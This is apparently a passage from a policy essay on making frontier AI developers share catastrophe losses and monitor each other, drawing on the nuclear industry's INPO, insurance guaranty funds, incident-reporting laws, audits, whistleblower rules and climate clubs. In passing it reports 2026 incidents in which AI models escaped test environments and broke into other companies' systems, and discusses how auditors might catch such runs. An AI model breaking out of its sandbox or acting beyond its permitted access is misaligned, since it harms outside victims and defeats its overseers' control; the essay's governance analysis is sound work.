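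If four rivals had to pay the other $40 billion, the same precaution would save them a combined $200 million a year. They could offer the developer the missing $50 million and spend, say, $30 million checking that it took the precaution. No rival would do this alone, because even the largest, with a 35 percent share, would spend $80 million to save $70 million. Monitoring a competitor is also a public good for the others, so they need a joint body to do it.

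### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities set up such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) explains how it works. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor belongs to it, and the 22 members provide most of its budget of about $110 million. Inspectors visit each plant roughly every two years and give the utility a written report and a numerical rating. Many of the inspectors work for other utilities. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and staff on longer loans make up about a third of its technical workforce.

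Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the chair of the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

If a utility doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive, and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Trout recounts that INPO once brought about the removal of a utility's two top executives by giving the board and the NRC warnings that the two had ignored. Chief executives also have to explain their results to each other.

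These ratings affect what utilities pay for insurance. NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). NEIL's members must join INPO, which gives NEIL its reports on them. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that a suspended utility would find it harder to get insurance.

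Nuclear operators can therefore see how careful their competitors are and put real pressure on the careless ones, but AI developers currently can't do either.

### How much of this is due to loss sharing?

American reactors have become far more reliable. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91 percent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workplace accident rates had also fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. In 1998, MIT researchers cited by Camacho credited INPO's work with part of the improvement in reliability.

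INPO supplied most of these figures itself, though one of its executives gives utility staff most of the credit for the improvement in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Some of the improvement also began before INPO existed. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) shows average output rising steadily from less than 50 percent in the early 1970s. Reliability is also only a rough guide to the risk of a catastrophe, and catastrophes are too rare for us to measure that risk by counting them.

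Regulation changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, for example, the NRC began requiring utilities to insure their sites against the cost of cleaning up an accident, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion. Because every utility joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with. The threat of losing a licence or facing stricter rules also backed the peer pressure throughout.

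The years before the Three Mile Island accident provide a rough test of loss sharing alone. From 1975, a law made nuclear operators liable for each other's accidents through retrospective premiums. Trout points out that they still created no effective body to police themselves until after the accident. This is evidence against the idea that sharing losses is enough to make competitors monitor each other, although operators then owed at most $5 million per reactor, too little to matter much to a utility.

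In 1979, utilities realized that one company's accident could put them all out of business. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his colleagues. Taylor and Wolak use this shared risk to explain why banks never policed each other as utilities did. Electricity can come from other sources, so a government can close every reactor, but it can't do without banks. Regulators also controlled what nuclear plants earned, so taking risks brought little extra profit.

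AI developers look much more like banks when it comes to profit, since the winner of a race could earn an enormous amount. It is harder to guess whether governments would shut down the whole industry after a disaster. Safety also pays for itself more directly in nuclear power, where recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A precaution against a model escaping its test environment may save an AI developer nothing in an ordinary year.

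NEIL deserves some of the credit, but its members pay premiums in advance, and those premiums depend partly on their ratings. This is quite different from a promise to compensate a rival's victims in the future, with no premium charged for the risk.

### What happened when insurers and banks had guarantees

The state guaranty funds that inspired Friedman's proposal require insurers to cover each other's failures. In *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), Lee, Mayers and Smith compared property and liability insurers' investments before and after the funds were introduced, which happened in different years in different states. The investments became riskier, whereas effective monitoring between insurers should have made them safer. The increase in risk came from insurers owned by shareholders, not from mutuals.

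A study of life insurers from the same year is more encouraging. Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan found that insurers took more risk in states that let the survivors recover their payments through lower taxes than in states where the survivors bore the cost themselves. Competitors do seem to restrain each other, or at least to lobby for stricter supervision, when their own money is at stake. (The two groups of states may have differed in other ways.)

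Research on deposit insurance mostly finds moral hazard. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where the law and supervision were weak. The effect was larger when the insurance covered more and when the government, not the banks, ran it. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) studied banks in 96 countries around the 2008 financial crisis and found that banks in countries with generous insurance were riskier before the crisis and less risky during it. The harm outweighed the benefit, but good supervision reduced the harm.

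These results probably overstate the moral hazard for AI developers. Guaranteeing deposits removes customers' reason to avoid a reckless bank, which causes much of the moral hazard in banking. The victims of an AI accident would mostly be strangers who had never chosen the developer, so guaranteeing their compensation could not make them less watchful.

A loss-sharing scheme among Indiana banks worked from 1834 to 1865. The banks guaranteed each other's debts without limit, and a joint board could inspect any of them and close it. No member failed in that period, according to the economic historian Charles Calomiris. New York's scheme had many more banks, each of which owed only a limited amount for the others, and it ran out of money in the 1840s. Indiana's banks were few, had a lot to lose and could shut each other down. AI developers are also few, but Google seems unlikely to let Anthropic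 and OpenAI vote to close its AI business.

Charging every company the same price regardless of risk seems to be a large part of why sharing losses can make companies less careful. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks after Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for cleanups whatever the condition of an owner's tanks. Owners then had to buy private insurance, which still covered their losses but cost more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20 percent.

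### Trout's test for when insurance helps

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurance makes some companies more careful, and others less careful, than they would be without it. Uninsured companies may already take far too little care. Insurance can improve matters only if there is already a problem, and only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates.

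The room for improvement is greatest for rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders. Customers can punish a company for an unreliable product, but a non-customer who loses power in an accident has no such influence. Trout argues that frontier developers are also likely to take too little care because they are racing for market share, can copy much of each other's safety research without paying for it, may expect a government rescue, and tend to have optimistic founders.

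Whether an insurer tries to make companies more careful depends on whom and what it insures. Close inspection is worth the cost for a few very large policies, but not for thousands of small ones. An insurer exposed to a catastrophe has to study the danger beforehand, because it can't wait for claims and then adjust its prices. The research on pollution that Trout reviews broadly fits this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent leaks had little benefit or made companies less careful, but insurance against large spills seemed to make them more careful.

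Insurers can also judge a rare danger better than officials do. In 1981, researchers calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review found that experience had been closer to the insurers' figure. Insurers do much worse with dangers nobody has thought of, such as the scale of the September 11 attacks, and AI may pose many dangers of this kind.

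Trout prefers a single specialised insurer because competing insurers can benefit from safety research they didn't pay for. If one insurer funds research that makes models safer, another can offer the same developers a lower price the next year. A mutual has a further advantage because the companies it insures own it. They keep the money saved when there are fewer accidents, know the technology, and have less to gain by deceiving their own insurer. The funds and the mutuals in the 1997 study fit this reasoning, though mutual insurers may simply be more cautious companies.

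For the same reasons, Trout would not let a developer meet an insurance requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer alone owns. The people running a captive share the developer's optimism and have no reason to pay for research that would help rivals. The developer would in effect still be covering its own losses. Google and Microsoft would probably use captives if the law allowed it, leaving smaller developers to find cover without them.

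The proposed law would require a few leading developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named kinds of catastrophe. If they failed to form a mutual, the government could require insurers to provide the cover jointly at a higher price. That amount is small compared with the losses that shared residual liability is meant for, but the main purpose would be to pay for inspectors who have a reason to care what they find.

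### Do Friedman's safeguards work?

Friedman gives three main replies to the moral hazard objection. Rivals would normally pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, each company's share would depend on how risky it was, and any earlier help would be a loan.

The first reply is correct but incomplete. In the example at the start of this section, the developer pays its full $20 billion with or without the scheme, so the scheme gives it no new reason to be careless or careful. The precaution still costs it $150 million and saves it $100 million. Any improvement has to come from its rivals. If the rivals started paying once the developer had paid $10 billion, the precaution would save the developer only $50 million.

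Loans would largely fix that, because a developer that had to pay the money back would again bear the full $20 billion. They would be little help after a bankruptcy, when there might be nobody left to repay them. A developer that survived with huge debts would also have less to lose from a second accident. Trout cites studies that found companies with thin profits had more workplace injuries or less safe products.

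Risk-based shares give a weaker incentive than they seem to. In Friedman's scheme, a developer's riskiness determines how much it pays for other companies' accidents. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that an accident at another company leaves the rest with a $40 billion bill. A developer that became safe enough to cut its share from 20 to 18 percent would save $8 million a year on average, far less than the $50 million it would need to save for the precaution to be worthwhile.

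The formula would also have to reflect improvements in the developer's safety, which measures of size such as computing power and revenue can't do. Trout accepts that such crude prices can do little to make a company more careful, but argues that they can still discourage it from doing too much of something dangerous. That could be valuable in a race, though the prices would fall on careful and careless developers alike.

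Nuclear insurers can use inspection ratings, which are a better measure than size. The ratings that the operators' liability insurer gives after its own inspections tend to agree with INPO's safety index and the NRC's reports, which suggests that the inspectors are measuring something real. Nobody has shown similar agreement among inspections of AI developers. A scheme could base contributions on size at first and move to inspection results as inspectors learned what to look for, but incentives to be careful would then be weakest in the early years.

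### Would a safe developer agree to pay for a reckless one?

Suppose a reckless developer has a 2 percent chance each year of leaving a $40 billion bill, and a careful rival would owe a quarter of it. The careful company would take on an expected cost of $200 million a year and get little in return. It would presumably refuse to join unless the law required it or joining brought another benefit, such as a cap on its own liability or the right to inspect the reckless company.

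The careful developer may already have a much larger stake in its rival's behaviour than loss-sharing would give it. If a disaster elsewhere in the industry took 10 percent off the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders would lose $150 billion, which is 15 times the company's $10 billion share of the bill. The 10 percent is a guess, but the shared bill would have to be very large to matter as much as the damage to the industry's reputation.

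This weakens the case for using loss sharing to motivate peer monitoring. The largest developers probably already have enough reason to care about each other's accidents, but they lack a way to see inside each other's companies and insist on changes. Friedman expects companies that share losses to negotiate safety standards and outside audits. They might, but a careless developer could refuse the audits and still have its rivals' guarantee. A law that required developers to share losses without giving anyone the right to inspect would leave careful developers paying for risks they couldn't control. If the law also made inspection a condition of operating, loss sharing would give the inspectors' backers a reason to take the inspectors seriously.

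### Could monitoring turn into collusion?

Companies that pay for each other's accidents also share an interest in keeping damages low, and hiding evidence can be cheaper than preventing harm. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out in court. According to Trout, other nuclear utilities then pressed for a settlement to avoid more bad publicity, and the case ended abruptly. Peer pressure among these same utilities is also the best example of monitoring that works.

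A joint insurer could have a similar motive to hold standards down. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If one insurer covers every developer, a new safety technique at one company could raise the normal standard and make the others easier to sue. This is another reason Trout favours strict liability, which would give the insurer more to gain from preventing harm.

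Members could also use safety rules against competitors. The large developers could require tests that only they can afford, then charge higher contributions to a small company that can't run them. Friedman proposes writing an antitrust exemption into the law so that developers could agree on safety practices without fear of a lawsuit. An exemption that broad would also protect anticompetitive agreements, unless an outside body had to approve the rules.

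INPO's rules deal with part of the problem. Members promise not to use its information to gain a competitive advantage, and they try to keep its documents out of lawsuits. The public never sees a plant's rating. But if INPO learns that a utility has broken federal safety rules, it has to make sure the NRC finds out. An AI body would need the same exception, and probably a duty to tell victims as well. Otherwise, confidential inspections could let the whole industry learn of a danger that nobody else knew about.

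Borrowing inspectors from other companies would be harder in AI than among utilities. Utilities often serve separate areas, so an engineer from one can usually inspect another's plant without learning much that would help win customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see research that would be very valuable to OpenAI. Permanent inspectors who worked for neither company would be safer, but they would find it harder to keep up with the technology.

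## How can members be held to the rules and outsiders drawn in?

Inspectors achieve little if a developer does better by hiding its incidents from them. A company that cares only about money will hide an incident unless

chance of discovery × penalty > gain from hiding.

With a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the fine alone deters concealment only when hiding the incident would save the developer less than that. In the earlier example, a full report without legal protections cost the developer $3.5 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the developer from hiding that incident even if discovery were certain.

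But a company that hides an incident risks more than the fine. The table adds invented figures for extra damages and lost business.

| What discovery would cost the developer | Concealment deterred at a one-in-two chance | Concealment deterred at a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (a first fine) | under $0.5 million | under $0.1 million |
| $3 million (a repeat fine in New York or Illinois) | under $1.5 million | under $0.3 million |
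| $6 million (a first fine and $5 million in extra damages) | under $3 million | under $0.6 million |
| $21 million (the same, and $15 million in lost business) | under $10.5 million | under $2.1 million |

Only the losses in the last row, with a one-in-two chance of discovery, would deter a developer from hiding the $3.5 million incident.

Lawsuits put less pressure on developers to report incidents than they could, because New York and Illinois give victims no right to sue over a missed report, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. Victims can still sue over the harm itself, and a jury may award more if it hears about a cover-up.

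Discovery can also erase the gain from concealing an incident. If victims sue and customers leave once they find out, the developer has only delayed those losses. With a 50% chance of discovery, it keeps the gain half the time and pays the fine the other half, so a $1 million fine deters concealment worth up to $1 million, twice as much as the simple rule suggests.

Repeated concealment is riskier still. Suppose a developer hides three incidents, each with a one-in-two chance of discovery, and finding any one leads investigators to the others. The chance of getting caught is 87.5 percent. If a court fined the developer $1 million for the first incident and $3 million for each of the others, the expected fines would be about $6.1 million, or about $2 million per incident, compared with $500,000 for hiding a single incident.

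### Making discovery likelier

Raising the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two deters as much as a fivefold increase in the penalty. It also uncovers incidents that developers have overlooked, which no fine for concealment can do.

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such rule in a US state AI law. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. A disclosure regime could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and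 billing the developer.

The audit also has a gap, because it covers the section of the act on safety frameworks but not the separate section on the duty to report incidents. The auditor will have to check whether a developer follows its own published process for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, but not whether it reported every one of them to the state.

To check incident reporting properly, an auditor would need to see the records from which the developer chose what to report:

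- A full count of test runs and internal uses, with logs that neither the model nor the team running it could alter
- Network records of any traffic that left a test environment
- All security alerts, including those that staff closed as harmless
- Complaints from customers, suppliers, outside testers and people who believe the model harmed them
- Every decision not to report an event, with the reasons and the name of whoever made it

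The auditor should also be able to question staff in private. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in began, OpenAI's staff followed up on an alert and advised that the test that triggered it didn't need to be stopped. An auditor who read only incident reports would have missed this, but one who reviewed closed alerts might have asked more questions.

Random checks alone would be inefficient. An auditor would have to review about 55,000 random runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of Anthropic's six troubling runs among 141,006. Starting with the runs that contacted an outside address would make more sense. An auditor could also plant a few fake incidents in the logs and see whether the company's own process caught them.

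### Whistleblowers and outside witnesses

Staff often know about an incident long before an auditor arrives. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee in California is protected from retaliation for telling the authorities about a critical safety incident that they reasonably believe the company failed to report. Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to each person who raises one, and tell the board each quarter what concerns staff have raised.

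Protection is narrower when nobody has broken the law. The law then protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities a danger that meets its high threshold for catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. To be protected, an engineer outside the safety team who saw a model break into another company's computers might therefore have to argue that the break-in was a reportable incident, but the Hugging Face case showed that such a break-in probably isn't one.

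The law gives contractors and outside evaluators no protection. This is a serious gap, since Irregular and AISI were the first to notice several of the 2026 incidents. An evaluator that reports a client to the state may lose that client's business.

California's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a large developer. Employees can also sue, but commentators disagree about what they could win. LawAI expects damages to be available, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages.

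A disclosure regime could close some of these gaps by contract. Members could agree to require any outside tester they hire to report incidents directly to the regime's administrator, so a tester who reports one is only following the contract. Victims could also report to the administrator.

The administrator could then compare one member's reports with another's. When Anthropic discovered that Irregular's test environment had an open internet connection, an administrator with a list of Irregular's clients could have asked them all that day to check their own tests. The administrator could also compare rates. If another developer ran 500,000 similar tests and had troubling runs at Anthropic's rate, it would have about 21. If it reported none, its models might be safer or its tests better sealed, but the administrator would have reason to look more closely.

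### Penalties that grow with the offence

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the lasting ones usually punished first or minor offences lightly and repeated or seriously damaging ones more harshly. A small penalty shows everyone that somebody is checking, without driving away a member that made a mistake.

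For AI developers, a late report might lead to a private warning, a second to a fee, and a third to an extra audit at the member's expense. The penalty for deliberately hiding a serious incident should start much higher, because a single hidden AI failure might lead to a catastrophe elsewhere, whereas Ostrom's farmers could survive a neighbour who took too much water once.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises a proposal by Noam Kolt and colleagues for something like a bond. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Because the scheme would already hold the money, it would not have to sue for it, which would be especially useful against a foreign member with no assets nearby.

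But returning the money in stages weakens the threat. If a developer put up $20 million and got back $4 million a year, it would have only $4 million at stake in the fifth year. With a 50% chance of discovery, the bond would deter concealment worth up to $10 million at the start but only $2 million by then. Members could instead keep a constant sum on deposit and receive the interest. The deposit would have to depend on revenue, because $20 million could bankrupt a start-up but would be trivial for Google. Forfeited money should go to victims or safety research rather than to rivals, who would then have a reason to find violations.

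A loss-sharing regime can impose a stronger penalty by raising the offender's share of future losses. Suppose members face a 1 percent chance each year of having to cover a $40 billion loss. Raising one member's share from 20 to 25 percent would cost it $20 million a year on average, far more than any fine in the state AI laws. A member's share should rise for concealing an incident but never for having one, since that would make honest reporting more expensive.

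Expulsion is a milder penalty than it sounds because an expelled developer no longer has to report incidents or help pay for its rivals' accidents. In the earlier $40 billion example, expelling developer A would save it $14 billion. A careless company that regretted joining might even break the rules to get expelled.

Suspending an offending member's benefits while keeping its duties would usually be better than expelling it. The member could lose its vote and its access to other members' analysis but still have to report and contribute. Shipowners' clubs already hold former members to payments for the years they belonged, and an AI pool could do the same. The threat of expulsion deters members only if they would also lose something outside the regime, as an American nuclear operator would if suspension from its industry's safety institute made insurance hard to get.

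### Liability protection for those who opt in

Rewards can draw in developers that no one can punish. In the earlier example with eight developers, a members-only benefit worth more than 1.5 would make joining worthwhile whatever the others did.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protection from lawsuits as a reward for voluntary certification. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Each certified developer would undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of its model could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers injuries and property damage.

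The protection would not apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and a certifier could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. It also would not cover harm to outsiders from a model that escaped its developer's own systems, so developers would still have been liable for break-ins like those of 2026. If the commission closed down a negligent certifier, every developer certified by it would lose protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier, but the commission might hesitate to close one down because doing so would punish careful companies along with careless ones.

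Ball argues that lawsuits are a slow and erratic way to govern a technology with so many uses. Judges and juries without technical expertise would set the standards. By most estimates, victims receive only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases. Telephone companies are not liable when a customer commits fraud by phone, and Ball thinks AI developers should have similar protection.

California's SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball is a fellow, published an *Open Letter* in which a group of scholars supported the bill. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom expected similar bills in other states.

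Critics think such protection removes too much of the incentive to be careful. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* argues that SB 813 would have removed companies' main reason to make systems safe before release and placed a heavy burden on the certifiers. LawAI raised a related concern about an earlier California bill, writing that developers should ask what would make their systems safe, not just what the rules require.

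OpenAI backed a cruder version in Illinois in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would shield a developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of damage, if the developer had published and followed a safety protocol, published a transparency report, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would require neither a certifier nor incident reports. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes the two companies' conflict over liability in the state.

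This is close to the opposite of what a loss-sharing regime needs. If the law excuses a developer from liability for a catastrophe, its rivals owe nothing under Friedman's proposal either, so the victims get nothing from any of them. Ball suggests a variation that would fit much better, in which protection applies only to harm below a limit, such as $500 million. Developers that joined a disclosure and loss-sharing regime could then be protected from many ordinary lawsuits but would still be liable for a disaster.

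### Information, insurance and government contracts

The members-only data and technical help that Gailmard and colleagues suggest could also attract outsiders. But an outsider that never hears about a dangerous flaw may cause an accident, so a sensible regime would share urgent warnings widely and reserve the slower, more detailed help for members.

Insurance would be a strong reward for joining if enough were available, but insurers now sell frontier developers so little cover that losing it would barely hurt them. A mutual insurer could change that. Government contracts are easier to use as an incentive because a government sets the requirements for its suppliers. A rule that federal agencies could buy only from members would affect developers with large public contracts, but not those without any. The government might also be reluctant to exclude a non-member whose model it needed for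 defence.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) worked out how large a penalty on outsiders would have to be in a similar problem. He simulated a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

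Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices. The table shows why, using the example of the United States at a carbon price of $25 a ton, with all the other high-income countries already members.

| | US net benefit if it joins | US net benefit if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | –$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion a year | –$8.2 billion a year |
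| 4 percent tariff | $35.5 billion a year | –$8.6 billion a year | $44.1 billion a year |

Without a tariff, the United States would pay $11.9 billion a year to cut emissions as a member but only $0.3 billion as an outsider, while still getting most of the benefit of other countries' cuts. The tariff makes joining the better choice, because the United States would collect it as a member and pay it as an outsider.

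A 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation at carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, and a 5 percent tariff captured nearly all of them at $50. At $100, the club mostly failed because cutting emissions cost so much that most countries preferred to pay the tariff. With few members, the tariff also covered little trade. A very demanding AI regime could fail in the same way.

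Nordhaus's penalty works partly because it benefits the countries that impose it. In the model, an extra 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1 percent and lowers Chinese income by 0.018 percent. Members therefore have no reason to back down, unlike the seven developers in the earlier example, who would have hurt themselves by abandoning an agreement over one refusal. But the model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus would change international trade law to forbid retaliation. These results come from simulations, and no group of countries has tested the penalty at that scale.

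### Could market access or computing power replace the tariff?

Access to a large market is the closest equivalent for AI. The EU already requires developers that sell powerful models there, wherever they are based, to report serious incidents. It could in principle also require them to join a loss-sharing regime. But a ban on outsiders' models would deprive the members' own customers of cheap products, and governments might not keep it for long. A levy on outsiders' sales would be more like Nordhaus's tariff, because it would raise money that could go into the pool.

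Downloadable models would largely escape a levy because they are often free. Governments could charge the cloud companies that run these models for customers, but not people who run them on their own machines. China could also retaliate against American companies.

Governments could let chip makers and data centres serve only developers that had joined, since frontier models need enormous numbers of advanced chips from a few suppliers. Ball points out that this approach has limits. American export controls have already led to smuggling and encouraged China to invest in its own chips, and people can now train modest models on computers scattered around the world. Once there is another source of good chips, the threat loses its force. Refusing to sell chips also costs the seller money, whereas Nordhaus's tariff raises money for the country that imposes it.

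The United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons, so it has less left to withhold from Chinese developers. It could offer them more chips in exchange for joining, but few American politicians would support that. Controlling access to computing power is therefore a more promising way to influence American and European developers that rent it from large cloud companies.

### Foreign, open-weight and small developers

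Reporting across borders has barely begun. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The exchange of risk information between countries was among the clearest gaps.

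Since November 2025, China has required companies that operate networks there to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, generally within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Since 2023, it has also required providers of public generative AI services to report illegal content to the authorities. Neither rule requires anyone to warn a foreign developer. The cybersecurity rule mainly covers harm to an operator's own network, so if a Chinese model broke into another company, the victim would probably have a clearer duty to report than the developer.

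People from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and the AI developer MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference report, which calls for coordinated incident reporting between countries. The report provides some basis for going further, although it doesn't commit these companies to anything. A modest first step would be for American and Chinese developers to send warnings through a neutral body. The warnings would describe how a failure happened but leave out the prompts or code that would let someone repeat it.

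A regime that required complete usage records would in effect exclude publishers of downloadable weights, which can't monitor most uses of their models. These publishers could still report what they found before release, accept reports from users and warn known users about flaws. Cloud companies that run the models could report what happens on their own systems. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly recommend dividing responsibility according to who controls a model and can respond to problems. Sharing losses would be harder because it raises the earlier question of who should pay when someone else has altered the model.

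A regime can reach small developers easily but may cost them too much. Contributions and deposits can scale with revenue, and several small companies could share an auditor. Small companies should have the same duty to report serious incidents as large ones, because a start-up's model can be as dangerous as Google's.

The public doesn't always know which companies a law covers. In January 2026, according to LawAI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet California's definition of a large frontier developer. Illinois will require large developers to file a statement each year from 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill directed the state to publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone could then ask why a company was missing.

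### Would members lose business to outsiders?

Companies often object that rules that bind only members will send customers to competitors outside the regime. If those competitors were less careful, the regime could make accidents more likely.

For incident disclosure, the objection is fairly weak. A developer with $500 million in revenue that filed one of the $3.5 million reports each year would spend 0.7 percent of its revenue on it, and most members would be far larger. Few customers would switch over such a small price difference, and some might prefer a supplier that other developers and an auditor were watching. Delays matter more, because a developer that stopped testing for a month after every incident could fall behind a rival that carried on.

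Loss sharing is a more serious case. A 1 percent annual chance of a $14 billion bill has an expected cost of $140 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of sales for a company with $50 billion in revenue. After a disaster, though, the member would have to pay the $14 billion while outsiders could cut their prices and hire its staff. Paying in instalments would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

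Governments could remove outsiders' advantage by charging them about what members pay, as American states did with escrow payments from cigarette makers outside the tobacco settlement. A matching charge protects members but may not persuade anyone to join. Nordhaus found that tariffs based on the carbon in each import did little to increase participation in a climate agreement, because they affected too small a part of a country's emissions. A charge would attract outsiders only if it exceeded what they saved by staying out.
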